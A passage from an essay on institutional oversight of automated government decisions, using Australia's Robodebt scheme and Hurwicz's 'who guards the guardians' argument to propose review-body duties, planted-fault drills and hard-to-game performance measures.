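- Agency heads and their staff should have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help an investigation.
- The Ombudsman should gain another power to obtain information, modelled on the Auditor-General's.
- An agency's legal division should oversee its replies.
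- The Ombudsman should log communications with the agency.
- He should be able to refer questions to the tribunal that was about to replace the old one.

The third might have changed the outcome in February 2017, when the lawyers wanted to hand over the 2014 advice and lost the argument. But lawyers who answer to the same department head are a weak safeguard, as the second piece of advice showed. All five concern what the Ombudsman can find out or pass on, and none would require him to publish an awkward passage that his own staff had drafted.

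The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a body that would audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use, and to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert who could compare the rule with the statute might have found the fault in a few hours.

A report by an Australian parliamentary committee describes a bill to introduce the duty to assist and the stronger power to obtain information. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman had been implemented.

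The government repaid what it had collected and added A$112 million in a settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021. After the Royal Commission's evidence came out, the victims' lawyers reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. Nobody faces prosecution as a result of the anti-corruption investigation, partly because key admissions to the investigators can't be used in a criminal trial.

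### The regress of guardians

The National Anti-Corruption Commission itself needed checking. The Royal Commission referred six people to it in July 2023, and in April 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action. Complaints followed, and a separate inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired High Court judge then reconsidered the referrals and found that all six deserved an investigation. The final report appeared 32 months after the referral and found two of the six corrupt.

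An inspector who corrects mistakes also has to be checked, and so does whoever checks the inspector. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. Hurwicz (2007), in his economics Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, argued that this doesn't require an endless line of guards, because they can watch one another in a circle. The second guard watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third.

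Mutual watching works only if it makes the watched person truthful. A calculation, of a kind Hurwicz didn't give, shows how much depends on this. Suppose three bodies watch one another, and each can save 50,000 euros' worth of work by looking away but loses 200,000 euros in funding if its watcher reports it. Each body then does better by being diligent as long as its chance of being reported is above 25%. If a diligent watcher reports 60% of lapses, looking away costs a body 120,000 euros on average, which is more than the 50,000 it saves, so nobody does it.

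Now suppose all three have stopped watching, and only journalists might notice a lapse, with a 10% chance. Looking away then costs 20,000 euros on average and saves 50,000, so none of the three has a reason to start watching again. The same circle can therefore stay either honest or useless for decades. Hurwicz makes the related point that a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the law if everyone else is breaking it.

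A circle of overseers therefore needs someone who can restart it. Hurwicz relies on people he calls intervenors, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to restrain others. He thinks such people exist but are rare. Ambition can also lead people to intervene. In one of his examples, officials took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting that also helped their own careers. Voters can act as the highest guardians if elections are free and they can remove a supervisor. Robodebt supports this point, though the remedy was slow. The party that won the 2022 election, seven years after the scheme began, had promised a Royal Commission.

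Hurwicz also assumes that guards have the money, information and legal authority to do their work. The circle fails if the guards agree to ignore one another's lapses, which may be easy for three people who each need the others' silence.

Australia already had several oversight bodies. In a passage carried by Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission lamented the ineffectiveness of the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal work. But these bodies mostly worked alongside one another without checking one another. The tribunal ruled on individual debts while the Ombudsman examined the system. The law let the Ombudsman refer a legal question to the tribunal, but he never did. A government that wants its oversight bodies to check one another has to decide what each must send to the others. In the benefits system, every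 tribunal ruling against an automated decision should reach the review body within days, and the review body should have to report what it did about each one.

### Checks that would have helped

Publishing reasons takes little effort, and it helps most when reviewers also say what they left out. Every report should list the questions they did not examine, so that a minister can't quote it as an answer to those questions. Members who disagree should be able to publish a dissent, though they may start writing dissents for the press instead of persuading one another. In an office with a single head, like the Ombudsman's, the senior investigator could instead have the right to attach a note when the head removes a finding.

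Fixed terms protect members from dismissal and make the body less likely to fall into habits. If members serve six years without renewal and a third leave every two years, some will always be too new to share the others' assumptions. Staff who work with one authority should rotate for the same reason. These changes should be staggered because the body loses experience each time someone leaves. The body should also avoid having an acting head during a major investigation. Glenn was acting head only from January to April 2017, and although there is no sign that this influenced him, a temporary head has less time to win an argument with two departments.

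Courts protect the authority from a review body that suspends too readily. They can also settle whether a rule is lawful, but an authority can avoid a general ruling by giving in to each person who wins at a tribunal. The review body should therefore use its own right to go to court after, say, three tribunal rulings against the same rule. Claimants should also be able to challenge the body's refusal to act. Otherwise only the authority would challenge it in court, and it would become too reluctant to act.

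By July 2017, a senior barrister had publicly said that the Ombudsman missed the main question, but nobody had to reply. A duty to answer warnings in writing would have required the office to explain within a month why it considered averaging lawful, or admit that it had not decided. The duty should cover warnings from tribunals, auditors, the authority's own staff and recognised advice organisations. If it covered every complaint, the body would have little time for other work. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the record should show that the objection arrived before the decision, because a later objection could not have influenced it.

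A drill can test whether the review body is able to stop the AI system. An outside auditor could plant a fault in a copy of the benefits system and see whether the members find it, how long they take to vote and whether the payments stop. If the auditor plants ten faults over a year and the body finds six, its true detection rate could be from about 26% to 88%, so one year's result shouldn't decide whether anyone keeps their position. Even a good drill leaves out pressure from a minister who wants the system running by Friday, so the minister's office should take part in some drills.

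### Why a count of suspensions misleads

The number of suspensions is nearly useless by itself as a measure of a review body, though Parliament will want a number and this is the easiest to collect. A high count is ambiguous, as it is with emergency stops at an AI laboratory, and so is a count of zero. A body that suspended nothing last year may have overseen an excellent system, warned the designer early enough to get faults repaired, or stopped looking for faults. Suspensions also vary in scale, since one order may cover 40 refusals a day and another two million claims a year.

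The count becomes a less reliable measure once people are judged by it. If parliament rewards suspensions, the body will find reasons to suspend systems, and if parliament rewards a clean record, the body will avoid difficult systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the similar example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

A count of the problems reviewers catch doesn't show how many they miss. US airport screeners found more than 2,000 guns in hand luggage in 2014, but the following year undercover testers reportedly got banned items past them in 67 of 70 attempts.

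Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather count the decisions that change after a challenge, and the US court that approves secret intelligence surveillance has produced such a figure. The court refused only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that 24.4% of applications over three months had changed substantially after the court asked questions. This is a real but incomplete defence, because the judges, like the Ombudsman, depended on what the applicant told them. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the approved applications to monitor a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

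A review body therefore needs several measures, each of which makes another harder to fake.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the authority's proposals that changed after a challenge | Whether objections make any difference | The authority adds items it is happy to give up |
| Share of planted faults that the body found | Approval by habit | Someone tips off the members |
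| Share of suspensions that proved justified, compared with the body's own forecast | Too much caution or too little | The body counts any small defect as a justification |
| Days taken to answer a written warning | Warnings that nobody reads | The body sends stock replies |
| Length of a review, compared with the time between releases | Reviews of a version no longer in use | The designer calls a new release a minor update |

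If the Ombudsman's office had reported these figures in 2017, most would have looked respectable, because it finished its investigation in about three months and the department changed its letters. Only a planted fault or a written answer to the question about averaging would have revealed what the investigation missed. Parliament should therefore read the measures together and ask for the full file behind a few of them each year.

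The review body can't plant the faults or choose the files used to test it. A national audit office could do both, and audit offices in different countries already review one another's work. Foreign auditors have no career to protect or minister to please in the country they visit, so they are good candidates to check the national audit office.
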